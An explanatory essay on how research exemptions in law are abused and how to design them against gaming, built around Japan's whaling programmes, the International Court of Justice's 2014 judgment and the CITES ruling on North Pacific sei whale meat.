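# Research exemptions: how they are abused and how to design ones that resist gaming

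## What a research exemption is and why people abuse it

A research exemption frees an activity from some or all of a rule because the activity is research. Laws on medicines, toxic chemicals, dangerous pathogens, whaling, copyright, personal data and artificial intelligence contain such exemptions. They allow a hospital to give volunteers an unapproved drug in a clinical trial, or a laboratory to keep a few grams of a substance that no shop may sell. They also attract people whose real aim is not research. Relabelling means calling an activity research to gain the exemption, without changing the activity itself.

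Exemptions are common in law. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, searched the main bodies of US federal law by computer and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. Their count includes relief for small firms, old factories and emergencies as well as research, and it does not measure how much activity is exempt. Their explanation of why lawmakers grant relief also applies to research. Rules are generalisations, so they cover some cases that do not fit the reasons behind them.

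### Why laws exempt research

One reason for research exemptions is that knowledge benefits people other than those who produce it. A company that tests a new compound pays the whole cost of compliance, while rivals, patients and other scientists share in what it learns. A rule that companies can afford to follow for a finished product can therefore stop a study that society would want. Small-scale work also tends to carry less risk, since a trial with ten closely watched patients can harm fewer people than a product with a million buyers. The research exemption in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is also based on a principle, respect for the freedom of science.

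Safety research has a further claim to an exemption because it often needs the hazard it studies, as vaccine developers need the virus. In July 2026 the EU adopted a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows for legitimate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to check that it complies with the ban.

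These reasons all support a narrower exemption than researchers may ask for. The argument that research produces shared knowledge is weaker when researchers keep their results secret. The argument that the work is small in scale stops applying as the work grows, and it never applied to a virus that can spread from a single flask. The argument that a study needs the hazard justifies only the amount the study needs.

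### Four legal forms

Lawmakers write research exemptions in four main forms:

- Exclusion from scope: the law does not apply at all. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Permit: an authority must approve the work first. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government may issue a special permit to kill whales for research.
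- Notification: the researcher informs an authority and may then go ahead. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that notifies the European Chemicals Agency may make a substance for product research for five years without registering it.
- Lighter duties: the law applies, but with some duties relaxed. European data-protection law lets researchers reuse personal data that someone collected for another purpose, subject to safeguards.

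Coglianese and colleagues distinguish carveouts from dispensations. Carveouts, such as exclusions, are written into the rule and cover everyone in a category. Officials grant dispensations, such as permits, case by case. The difference matters for enforcement because a permit or notification leaves a record that an inspector can check later, while a company that relies on an exclusion may never have to tell anyone.

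The forms also differ in who decides whether the exemption applies. In a self-judging exemption, the user or the user's own government or funder decides. The whaling permit is self-judging because the whalers' own government issues it. An exclusion works much the same way in practice until a regulator or court investigates.

### When relabelling pays

The economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to research exemptions, this idea gives a short inequality. Relabelling pays when

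B > m + p × F

Here B is the cost the user avoids by escaping the rule, and m is the cost of making the activity look like research by writing a protocol, hiring scientists, and perhaps publishing a paper. The chance that an authority catches the user is p, and F is the penalty, including any loss of reputation.

Suppose compliance would cost a company $10 million, a passable research file costs $1 million, the chance of getting caught is 5%, and the penalty is $50 million. The expected penalty is $2.5 million, so falsely claiming the exemption costs $3.5 million in all and saves $10 million. At that penalty, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed (10 − 1) / 50, or 18%, to deter the company.

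The parts of a well-designed exemption act on different terms. An output rule, which limits what people may do with the products of exempt research, lowers B because a laboratory that may not sell its products gains less from the exemption. A purpose test, which is a rule for deciding whether an activity really serves research, raises m, for instance by requiring a testable hypothesis and raw data. Inspection and audit raise p, and sanctions raise F. The table shows how far each term would have to change to stop the company in the example, with the other terms held constant.

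| Design part | Term it changes | Relabelling stops paying when |
|---|---|---|
| Output rule | lowers B | B falls below $3.5 million |
| Purpose test | raises m | m exceeds $7.5 million |
| Inspection and audit | raise p | p exceeds 18% |
| Sanctions | raise F | F exceeds $180 million |

Two other parts mainly limit B. A quantity cap sets an upper limit on exempt activity or material, which restricts how much a user can gain. A sunset clause ends an exemption on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, which restricts how long a user can keep gaining.

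In the formula, more than tripling the penalty has the same effect as more than tripling the chance of getting caught. In practice, raising the chance of getting caught probably deters more. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it. A $180 million penalty may also exceed the value of everything the company owns.

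Regulators seldom know p, because undetected relabelling leaves no trace in the statistics, although tax authorities have measured false claims for research tax relief by auditing samples. There is some reason to expect p to be low. Coglianese and colleagues found that US agencies generally face weaker procedural requirements and less rigorous court review when they lift an obligation than when they impose one, so outsiders get fewer chances to notice a bad exemption. The inequality describes only researchers who would relabel if they stood to gain, and many would refuse as a matter of conscience.

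### Five kinds of gaming

In pure pretext, the simplest kind of abuse, the user does little or no research. Opponents of Japan's whaling programme accused it of this. A user with no research has to manufacture all the evidence of it, so m is high and a demanding purpose test is most effective.

In mixed-purpose cases, a genuine study also serves a commercial or military aim. The scientists and data are already there, so looking like research takes almost no extra effort. With m at zero, the chance of detection needed in the example rises from 18% to 20%. The larger problem is that an inspector who asks whether the work is research will truthfully be told yes. The Open Rights Group's *Overstretching Research-Specific Provisions* raised a related concern about a British government proposal to widen the definition of scientific research in data-protection law. The group feared, as a forecast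 rather than a finding of abuse, that companies would use personal data for profit under the guise of science.

Drift occurs when honest research turns into ordinary use. For example, a trial keeps enrolling patients after researchers have their answer, or a prototype starts doing the company's daily work. This can happen without anyone planning it, and a check at the start will find nothing wrong. The EU AI Act addresses drift in product research by ending the exemption once a company puts a system into service or places it on the market, which in EU law means making it available there for the first time. This works only if regulators can tell when either event has happened.

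Splitting means dividing work into pieces that each stay under a limit. Coglianese and colleagues warn that businesses learn over time to restructure their activities to fit an exempt category. They also describe many exemptions that depend on size, such as the one from the US health-insurance mandate for employers with fewer than fifty full-time staff. In the earlier example, a quantity cap that held the saving to $2 million would make relabelling unprofitable, since the label costs $3.5 million. But the company could file five claims of $2 million each. If the claims share one research file and each carries a fifth of the original penalty, the company again saves $10 million at an expected cost of $3.5 million. A cap therefore needs a rule for combining related projects.

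Finally, a company can seek looser rules or a more lenient regulator. It might move an experiment to a country that defines research more broadly, apply to the more lenient of two agencies, or lobby for a broader definition at home. If the new regulator catches 1% of false claims instead of 5%, the expected cost of the label in the example drops from $3.5 million to $1.5 million.

### Abuse and lawful use

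People can profit from a loosely drafted exemption without abusing it. US law exempts a new medical device from full premarket approval if it is substantially equivalent to one already approved. Coglianese and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% of devices go through the full process. Manufacturers who take the shorter route are doing what the law allows, so if the result is bad, the fault lies in the drafting.

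In *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000), the European Court of Justice set a test for distinguishing lawful use of a rule from abuse. In 1987 a German company exported starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds from the European Community. The Swiss buyers, two companies with the same address and the same managers, sent the goods straight back into the Community, unaltered and by the same means of transport. The exporter had met every formal condition for the refund. The court held that abuse requires both that the operation defeated the purpose of the rule despite formal compliance and that the person intended to gain the advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. It left the question of intent to the German court.

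By analogy, a company abuses a research exemption if it set up its study to get the exemption and the study serves none of the purposes for which lawmakers exempted research. A company that does real research and reads a vague definition in its own favour meets neither condition.

The court added that repaying the refund is not a penalty, so authorities can demand it without a specific legal basis for punishment. This makes recovery easier, but repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If a company spends $1 million on the research label to save $10 million, and risks only having to repay the $10 million, it will go ahead unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 90%. Where the use is lawful, there is no penalty and more audits change nothing, so lawmakers have to redraft the exemption to make it worth less or harder to claim.

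Redrafting has limits too. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, model a legal system as a function that picks out the lawful options from those available to a person. They prove that people can manipulate any reasonable system of this kind openly, without lying, by adding or removing options. In one of their examples, the law forbids killing an attacker when the victim can escape but permits it when the only alternative is death, so closing off the escape makes the killing lawful. An exemption for dangerous experiments "where no safer method exists" would have the same weakness, since a team could keep it by never developing a safer method. Rules against evasion can reduce such manoeuvres but not eliminate them. The proof does not show how often people use them.

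Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, compares the usual remedies for evasion. Narrow rules need constant rewriting and still lag behind the people they target, while broad standards catch people who deserve no punishment. Buell prefers to look at the actor's state of mind, as the European court did with its test of intent. That should work well against pure pretext, but it is less promising for mixed purposes, where the scientific intention is real, and for drift, where the user may not have planned to evade anything.

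### Two errors

The designer of an exemption can err by exempting fake research or by blocking real research. Requiring stricter proof makes the first error less common but usually makes the second more common, because honest researchers have to supply the proof too.

How bad the trade-off is depends on how hard it is to fake the evidence. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a regulator whose applicants can falsify the test's inputs, as some carmakers did with emissions. If faking is hard enough, the regulator can set a pass mark that every qualified applicant reaches and no unqualified applicant finds worth reaching. If faking is moderately hard, the best test passes all the qualified applicants and some unqualified ones. If faking is easy, even the best test fails some qualified applicants and passes some unqualified ones. If faking takes no effort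 or money, the regulator learns nothing useful without some way to detect it.

Their best test also sets the pass mark above the true standard, so some qualified applicants have to exaggerate to pass. For a research exemption, this suggests asking for evidence that is much harder for a pretender to produce than for a scientist. A long application form burdens both about equally. Real work produces raw data and laboratory notebooks, which a pretender has to invent.

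Reviewing research claims also takes time. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model an employer who can hire, fire or keep testing a worker, when bad workers can pay to imitate good ones. If the employer cannot commit to future decisions, it either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides immediately and may be wrong. A regulator reviewing research claims is in a similar position, and a long review can amount to a refusal for a short project.

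Copyright law offers evidence of the second error. In *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues report data showing that access barriers and restrictions on use impede researchers in the EU, and they propose a mandatory, open-ended research exemption. A 2025 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, describes how a strict "non-commercial" test can make earlier work legally doubtful when scientists rely on the exemption in good faith and their university's technology office later finds a commercial use for the results.

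American security researchers had a similar problem with the ban on breaking digital locks. Motherboard quoted one who testified that most people in the field do the research first and hope it was legal. The Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions from the ban, later loosened the exemption for good-faith security research. According to Infojustice, the exemption no longer depends on compliance with other laws, such as the federal computer fraud statute.

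The weight each error deserves depends on the hazard. Wrongly exempting a software test may cost a company some money, while wrongly exempting an experiment on a transmissible virus could start an outbreak. A standard of proof strict enough for the virus experiment would block much harmless software research.

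## Testing whether the purpose is research: the whaling judgment

In 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, alleging that Japan was using a research exemption to get round an international ban on commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided on 31 March 2014, sixteen judges had to determine whether a programme that killed hundreds of whales a year was for research. They applied a purpose test that did not depend on what Japanese officials wanted, and held by twelve votes to four that Japan had failed it.

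### A permit from the whalers' own government

The exemption is in the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling. Its member states form the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium that set the limit for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season.

Article VIII of the convention lets any member government grant its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions. Whaling that meets the article's terms is exempt from the moratorium. The permit holder must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. Selling the meat is therefore lawful under the convention, although a later ruling under a separate wildlife-trade treaty went against Japan over sei whale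 meat from the high seas.

Governments had to show proposed permits to the commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them, but the committee could only comment. When its members disagreed, it generally did not adopt even the majority's view.

Japan first objected to the moratorium, so under the convention's rules the moratorium did not bind it. It withdrew the objection in 1986, under American pressure according to Australia, and the moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japanese whalers began killing minke whales in the Antarctic under a research programme called JARPA. The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation set up in 1987 that the government subsidised and supervised.

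Japan first proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year under JARPA. It dropped the sperm whales, cut the minke figure to 300 for the first seven seasons, and later raised it to 400. Over 18 seasons the whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales. JARPA II followed without a break in November 2005, with yearly targets of 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Its stated objectives were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the management of minke whales.

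Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was to ensure whaling could continue "in some form or another". Japan replied that the case for the moratorium had been a lack of data on whale stocks, so it made sense to start collecting data as soon as possible.

### Two questions in place of a definition

Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the science, and that the Court could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. The Court disagreed, holding that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions as it likes, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable, meaning supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific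 evidence. Article VIII remained self-judging in daily practice, since no one could stop Japan from issuing a permit, but a court could now review the permit afterwards.

Australia wanted the judges to define scientific research. It proposed four criteria, based on the views of one of its experts, the mathematical biologist Marc Mangel: research should have defined and achievable objectives, use lethal methods only when nothing else would work, undergo peer review, and avoid harm to whale stocks. The judges rejected these criteria and offered no definition of their own. They thought the criteria described well-conceived research and did not interpret the words of the treaty. Article VIII expressly allows killing whales for research, and the convention has its own review by the Scientific Committee.

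The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. They quickly answered yes to the first question, because scientists on the programme were systematically collecting and analysing data. The outcome then depended on the second, which they decided by examining whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not rate the importance of those objectives or ask whether a better design existed.

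This approach suits mixed-purpose cases, because a court can find that more whales are killed than the research needs even when the research is genuine. The court also doesn't have to choose between rival schools of science, because it can judge the killing against the objectives the researchers wrote down.

### Why motives did not decide the case

There was evidence that Japan had commercial motives. In October 2012 the head of its Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat", and added that people prized the meat for its flavour when eaten raw. This statement might have been central under a test of intent like the one the European Court of Justice applied to the starch exporter.

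The International Court of Justice gave the statement a minor role. Japan had argued that commercial whalers take only valuable species, while researchers also take species of little value. The judges cited the statement as evidence that minkes are valuable, and since nearly all the whales Japan killed were minkes, the distinction did not help its case. They also reasoned that a state often pursues several goals with one policy, so a programme can be for research even if particular officials want other things from it. But those other goals cannot justify killing more whales than the research requires. For example, if the research objectives support killing 300 whales, a wish to keep the fleet employed cannot justify killing 850.

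The judges treated money in the same way. Selling the meat to pay for research did not by itself disqualify a permit, but a government could not have more whales killed to raise funds. Leaving motive aside was practical because research plans and catch records are easier to examine than the motives of a changing group of officials. It also meant that the judges made no finding that Japan acted in bad faith.

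### The seven factors applied

The judges listed seven things they might look at: decisions about lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how the researchers chose sample sizes, the gap between targets and catches, the time frame, the scientific output, and co-operation with related research.

#### Lethal methods

Both sides agreed that researchers cannot examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it. The judges therefore accepted that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself, but they criticised Japan for not studying whether it could kill fewer. Since 1986 the commission had recommended, by consensus, that governments consider non-lethal methods, and Japan accepted a duty to take such recommendations into account. Australia's experts described two decades of progress in techniques such as satellite tagging and taking small tissue samples from living whales.

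When a judge asked what analysis Japan had done before setting its targets, Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 on which the Scientific Committee had summarised its members' opposing views. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme, dated 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. The Court found no evidence of any feasibility study, either at the start or later.

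#### Scale and sample size

JARPA II's minke target was about double that of JARPA's last years, and its fin and humpback targets were new. Japan explained the increases by saying that JARPA II had more ambitious aims, especially studying the ecosystem and competition among species. But the two research plans overlapped heavily in subjects and methods. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA in December 2006, so it could not have based the larger target on that review's findings. In the first season, which was supposed to test feasibility, the whalers killed 853 minke whales. The judges asked why 440, the maximum target in JARPA's last season, would not have been enough.

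The researchers had calculated their sample sizes with a standard statistical formula, which Australia did not dispute. The formula gives the number of whales a team must examine each year to detect a trend of a given size over a given period. The table lists some of the sample sizes Japan calculated for detecting a trend in the share of mature female minkes that are pregnant, assuming the share starts at 90%.

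| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year, six-year study | Whales a year, twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

A longer study needs fewer whales each year because a steady decline adds up over time and becomes easier to tell from chance variation. To detect a yearly fall of 1.5%, a six-year study would kill a total of 3,978 whales and a twelve-year study 1,044. The researchers chose six years and a fall of 1% to 1.5%, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales a year. Other choices in the same table give figures as low as 18. A sound formula can justify almost any number, depending on the inputs, so the reasons for choosing them matter more than the arithmetic.

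Japan gave few reasons for its choices. Its research plan discussed the choice of inputs in some detail for only one of the six measures behind the minke target, the age at which the whales mature. Its explanations for the six-year period also changed. In writing, Japan said it needed at least three data points from each area. At the hearings it first linked the period to the programme's six-year review, then withdrew that explanation and linked it to the review cycle of the commission's procedure for setting catch limits. Japan's own expert, the Norwegian professor Lars Walløe, called the period "arbitrary", though the judges did not say it was wrong. They observed that a series of unexplained choices led to about 850 whales, which supported Australia's theory that Japan had picked the total first and fitted the statistics to it.

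The fin and humpback samples, by contrast, were too small. By Japan's own calculation, the researchers needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect the change they were looking for in age at maturity, yet the target was 50. They also used a twelve-year period for these two species and a six-year period for minkes, although the aim was to study competition among all three and the first review was due after six years. Walløe added that a random sample of fin whales was impossible because most lived north of the research area and the ships could take only the smaller ones. These weaknesses undermined the case for the large minke target, which Japan had justified by the need to compare the species.

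#### Targets and catches

The whalers met the minke target only once, in 2005–06, when they killed 853. They killed 505 and 551 in the next two seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons they took 18 fin whales, ten of them in the first, and no humpbacks, which Japan had given up at the request of the commission's chair. Japan blamed the low catches on a fire on its factory ship and sabotage by the activist group Sea Shepherd. The judges accepted that sabotage might have contributed in some seasons, but noted that the catches of 505 and 551 came before the incidents Japan had described.

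Japan left its targets and objectives unchanged when its catches fell short, whatever the causes. It told the Court that smaller catches could still give useful results if the study ran longer or accepted less precision. But Japan had no clear reason to aim for 850 whales if a few hundred were enough. If the study did need 850, along with fin and humpback whales, then it was failing and a scientist would have redesigned it.

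#### Time frame, output and co-operation

JARPA II had no end date. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem requires continuing work, and it offered reviews every six years as a check. The judges thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate for research. Such a time frame applies to a single programme, unlike a sunset clause, which ends the exemption itself.

By the time of the case, the whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II. Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's objectives. Japan also listed three conference presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee, but six of those papers were cruise reports. Its evidence of co-operation with other Japanese institutions concerned JARPA, not JARPA II. Walløe said international co-operation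 was difficult for personal and political reasons, because scientists disagreed about killing whales.

These last factors are weaker evidence than the sample sizes. A genuine long-term study can lack an end date, produce papers slowly or have no outside collaborators in a divided field, and the judges expected the main results to come after the six- and twelve-year research periods. The unexplained minke total, the fin and humpback samples that were too small by Japan's own figures, and the targets that never changed are harder to excuse. A judge doesn't need expertise in whale biology to see these problems, because each shows up when Japan's plans are compared with its own calculations and catches.

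The judges sided with Japan on one point, finding by thirteen votes to three that it had properly submitted its research plan to the Scientific Committee with all the required information. An exemption that depended only on correct paperwork would therefore have let JARPA II continue.

### What the dissenting judges said

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (Abraham, 2014) gives the most detailed criticism of the judgment. Ronny Abraham agreed that Japan could not be the final judge of its own permits and that the Court was right to avoid defining science. But he read "for purposes of" as referring to the aims a state actually pursues. Because a court must presume good faith, he would have ruled against Japan only if the methods were manifestly unsuitable for the stated objectives or the sample was manifestly too large, and he found neither. He wrote that "doubts are not proof" and thought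 the majority had merely accumulated doubts about the quality of the research.

Some of this criticism is fair. The majority never worked out what a reasonable number of whales would be, and it expected Japan to explain its choices even though Australia was making the accusation. Abraham could also cite Walløe, whose own calculation gave roughly 900 minke whales a year for a six-year study, though the majority noted that he had not given the Court his calculations.

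But Abraham's approach would make an exemption very hard to police. He accepted that a research programme may have commercial side benefits, so evidence of mixed motives would not be enough. To prove that a sample was manifestly excessive, an opponent would need to know how the researchers had chosen it, and only the state that issued the permit has that information. Asking that state for its reasons puts the burden on the party that can meet it most easily, because a team that had really designed a study around 850 whales would normally have its reasoning on file.

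*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected that the reasonableness test appears nowhere in the convention. Yusuf would have checked the permits against Article VIII and the commission's guidelines, and asked whether the convention's shift towards conservation now limited the right to kill whales for science. He also thought it paradoxical to call a programme scientific research and then hold that it was not for purposes of scientific research. Both findings can be true if the permit allows more killing than the research needs. If a study needs 300 whales and the permit allows 850, the programme is still research, but the permit to kill the other 550 is not for purposes of research.

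Yusuf's second and more damaging point is that the majority gave no method for finding the right sample size, so a government that wanted to comply could not tell how many whales it might take. He also noted that in 2012 the Scientific Committee had recommended using JARPA and JARPA II data in its model of the minke population. That is good evidence that the programme produced useful science, though it does not show that the science required 850 whales a year.

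Yusuf and a fourth dissenter, Mohamed Bennouna, complained that the Court had found a breach of the ban on commercial whaling without showing that JARPA II was commercial. The majority did not need to show this, because it read the ban as covering all whaling except valid research and subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples. A programme that falls outside the exemption is therefore automatically subject to the ban. Otherwise Australia would also have had to prove a commercial purpose, and whaling for other reasons, such as keeping a fleet in service, might have fallen outside both the ban and the exemption.

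Judge Hisashi Owada of the International Court of Justice traced the reasonableness standard to a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones in beef. The trade judges in that case had warned against replacing a government's scientific assessment with their own. Owada thought his colleagues had done that, in a field where they had no expertise. He would have presumed that Japan had acted properly and required Australia to prove otherwise.

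Kenneth Keith, who voted with the majority, applied a standard close to Owada's. He asked only whether coherent scientific reasoning supported the permits, not whether the programme was right or the best possible. Japan still failed because it could show no relevant studies behind its choice of lethal methods or its sample sizes. The judges therefore didn't have to act as scientists to reach this outcome, but they did have to make Japan produce its reasons. Owada and the majority really differed over that requirement.

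Under the majority's approach, a genuine research team that keeps poor records could lose an exemption it deserves. That risk seems acceptable here, since the work killed protected animals and the commission had been asking about non-lethal methods for nearly two decades when JARPA II began. The same demand for documents would be harder to justify for cheap, harmless research.

### A smaller programme under a new name

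The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and to grant no more for that programme. It refused Australia's request for an order against all future permits that were not for research, because every member already had that obligation. It said only that it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning. The Court imposed no fine, so a government that lost such a case risked little more than having to stop its programme.

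Japan called off its 2014–15 Antarctic hunt while the commission's scientists argued over whether they should still review JARPA II. Southern Fried Science's *Wailing about whaling* describes how Australia, New Zealand and Britain refused to discuss it and the committee reached a stalemate.

In September 2014 the International Whaling Commission told its Scientific Committee, in the *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (Resolution 2014-5), to check every programme against the factors in the Court's judgment. It also told the committee to consider whether data from killed whales were likely to improve conservation and management, a test the judges had not set. The commission requested that governments issue no more permits until the committee had reviewed the programme and the commission had considered the result. Japan opposed the resolution and, according to WWF's *Whaling commission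 shifts toward conservation agenda*, said that it would go ahead with a new programme regardless.

The new programme, NEWREP-A, began in the 2015–16 season. Its design addressed many of the Court's criticisms. Japan dropped the fin and humpback targets, set a twelve-year term and lowered the minke target to 333 a year. The commission meets only every two years, so the first hunt was over before its members could discuss the scientists' review.

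That review had left basic questions open. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Main items pointed out by the IWC's Scientific Committee* lists criticisms under Resolution 2014-5 next to Japan's planned responses. The document does not name the programme, but its references to an Antarctic conservation body and a first field season fit NEWREP-A. The committee could not tell whether non-lethal methods would be enough until Japan had done the recommended field and laboratory work. Japan promised to begin testing such methods in the first season, but considered it reasonable to keep killing whales until the tests confirmed that they worked. A government that decides when such tests are complete can continue lethal research for a long time.

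The committee also warned that the samples were probably too small to give meaningful results. The Court had faulted Japan for not explaining why its earlier sample was so large. Cutting the catch made the programme look more proportionate, but killing whales serves no research purpose if the sample is too small to answer the question.

Both sides then cited the judgment against each other. At the commission's October 2016 meeting, Japan's commissioner pointed out that the Court had assumed research whaling could continue and had not found lethal sampling unreasonable in itself (Channel NewsAsia, 2016). New Zealand's delegate answered that Japan had still not justified killing the whales.

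The International Whaling Commission adopted Resolution 2016-2, the *Resolution on Improving the Review Process for Whaling under Special Permit* (2016), by 34 votes to 17. Members stressed that they needed to make recommendations early enough for a government to consider them before it issued a permit. They created a working group to study the scientists' reports and advise the commission on each programme. Japan would not sit on the group, according to Reuters' *International watchdog votes to tighten rules on scientific whaling*. The resolution improved the review but, as Le Roux (2016) explained, it was not binding, and the commission could not police or punish its members.

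By then no state could bring a case like Australia's over NEWREP-A, although the purpose test still legally bound Japan. The 2010 case had rested on declarations in which both countries accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In October 2015 Japan changed its declaration to exclude disputes about research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, living marine resources.

| Programme | Antarctic seasons | Yearly minke target | Minke whales killed |
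|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987–88 to 2004–05 | 300, later 400 | more than 6,700 |
| JARPA II | 2005–06 to 2013–14 | 850 | about 3,600 by the time of the case |
| NEWREP-A | 2015–16 to 2018–19 | 333 | 1,332 |

The judgment ended JARPA II, brought one season without a catch, and led Japan to cut its minke target by 61%. The effect on actual killing was smaller, since the new target was only about a quarter below JARPA II's average catch of roughly 450, and more than three times the 103 whales caught in 2012–13. The case did not cover Japan's separate permit programme in the North Pacific. Le Roux put the total for Japanese research whaling since 1986 at more than 15,000 whales.

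### Leaving the convention

The Antarctic hunt ended through a political decision rather than a court ruling. In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and in December Japan announced that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and the next day it began commercial whaling in its territorial waters and its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

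Leaving the convention freed Japan from the moratorium, so its whalers could hunt in Japanese waters without calling it research. Japan also lost the right to issue special permits under Article VIII, and its fleet stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Since Japan had been the only country still whaling for research, the exemption fell out of use.

As of 2026, Japan remains outside the commission. Its whalers hunt minke, Bryde's, sei and, since 2024, fin whales in Japanese waters, under quotas that the government sets. They sell the meat openly as a commercial product.

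## Restricting what may be done with the products of research

The 2014 whaling judgment did not cover Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, where whalers kept killing endangered sei whales under separate special permits. That hunt ended after members of another treaty examined what happened to the meat. They applied an output rule, which left the choice of research to the researchers.

### A certificate for landing whales

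The treaty is CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, which had 183 members in 2018. Its Appendix I lists the species with the strictest protection and has included North Pacific sei whales since 1976. Members can opt out for a species by entering a reservation. Japan did so for other sei whale stocks in 1981, but not for the North Pacific stock.

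Under CITES, bringing an Appendix I animal into port from waters outside any country's jurisdiction counts as trade, even if the ship is returning home. The home government must first issue a certificate, and may do so only if satisfied that the specimen is "not to be used for primarily commercial purposes". In Japan the Fisheries Agency issued the certificates to the Institute of Cetacean Research, which also ran the Antarctic hunt. Another division of the agency, on the same floor of the ministry, gave the required scientific advice. Day to day, Japan judged its own compliance, as it did with the whaling permit. But the CITES Secretariat could open an inquiry without anyone suing Japan, and a Standing Committee of member states could find the certificates invalid under the treaty.

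The treaty does not define "primarily commercial purposes", so its members adopted guidance in 1985. CITES's *Introduction from the sea of sei whales (Balaenoptera borealis) by Japan* (2018), the Secretariat's report on the case, sets out the main principles:

- An activity is generally commercial if it aims at an economic benefit, in cash or otherwise, through resale, exchange, a service or any other economic use.
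- The test concerns the intended use of the specimen in the importing country. The reason for taking it from the wild is irrelevant.
- A use counts as primarily commercial unless its non-commercial side clearly predominates.
- Governments should authorise trade in Appendix I species only in exceptional circumstances.

Under the guidance, a government may also allow an import if the scientific purpose clearly predominates, the importer is a recognised scientist or institution, and resale is not the main intended use.

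A "specimen" can be any recognisable part of an animal. Japanese crews cut up the whales at sea, so the Secretariat could judge each part separately. It had no objection to the earplugs, eye lenses, sex glands and blubber samples that went to laboratories, and questioned only the meat and the rest of the blubber. Judging the parts separately makes mixed-purpose cases much easier to decide. The judges in the Antarctic case had to ask how many whales a genuine study needed, while the Secretariat could accept that a study was genuine and still object to the sale of the meat. The Secretariat gave no opinion on the scientific value of Japan's research, and it had no evidence that the trade was harming the sei whale population.

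### Where the meat and money went

From 2007 to 2016 Japan landed between 90 and 100 sei whales a year, leaving aside 2013, for which the Secretariat gave no figure. The Secretariat doubted that such a regular trade could be exceptional. In 2016 the 90 whales yielded about 925 tonnes of meat, blubber and other parts that the laboratories did not need. The following year, when the permit allowed 134 whales, the figure was 1,378 tonnes. In March 2018 Secretariat staff visited the port where the ships landed the whales, a nearby fish market and Tokyo's Tsukiji market, and confirmed that the meat reached consumers.

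The institute also showed them how it had divided its 2016 budget for North Pacific research:

| Item | Share of budget |
|---|---|
| Charter of ships, with fuel and crew, from a private company | 85% |
| Payment to a second private company for selling the meat and other by-products | 10% |
| The institute's own management, analysis and survey costs | 5% |

So the institute spent twice as much on selling as on its own research costs. The share spent on chartering ships is weaker evidence of a commercial aim, because ships are expensive for any ocean research and the same voyages supplied both the samples and the meat.

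The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigned against the hunt, reported that the research institute held shares in the company that owned the ships. It also reported that a subsidiary of the fleet operator took over sales in 2017 and was told to develop new products and sales channels. These links suggest a commercial interest, but the Secretariat could make its argument without them because it had seen the meat on sale.

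### Japan's defence

Japan mainly argued that the landings were not commercial because they were part of research programmes with special permits under the whaling convention. The Secretariat replied that a permit under one treaty does not prove compliance with another. Japan had issued the permits itself, and no international body had formally decided whether the North Pacific programmes were for research. Even if they were, the meat was not used in the research.

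Japan also pointed out that the institute was a non-profit body whose rules barred it from distributing any surplus to its members, that all proceeds went towards later research, and that the sales did not cover the programme's full cost. The Secretariat answered that the test was whether a sale brings an economic benefit, however the seller spends it. Sales that paid for only part of the research still brought one. Without this reading, any organisation could avoid an output rule by spending its sales income on more of the same activity.

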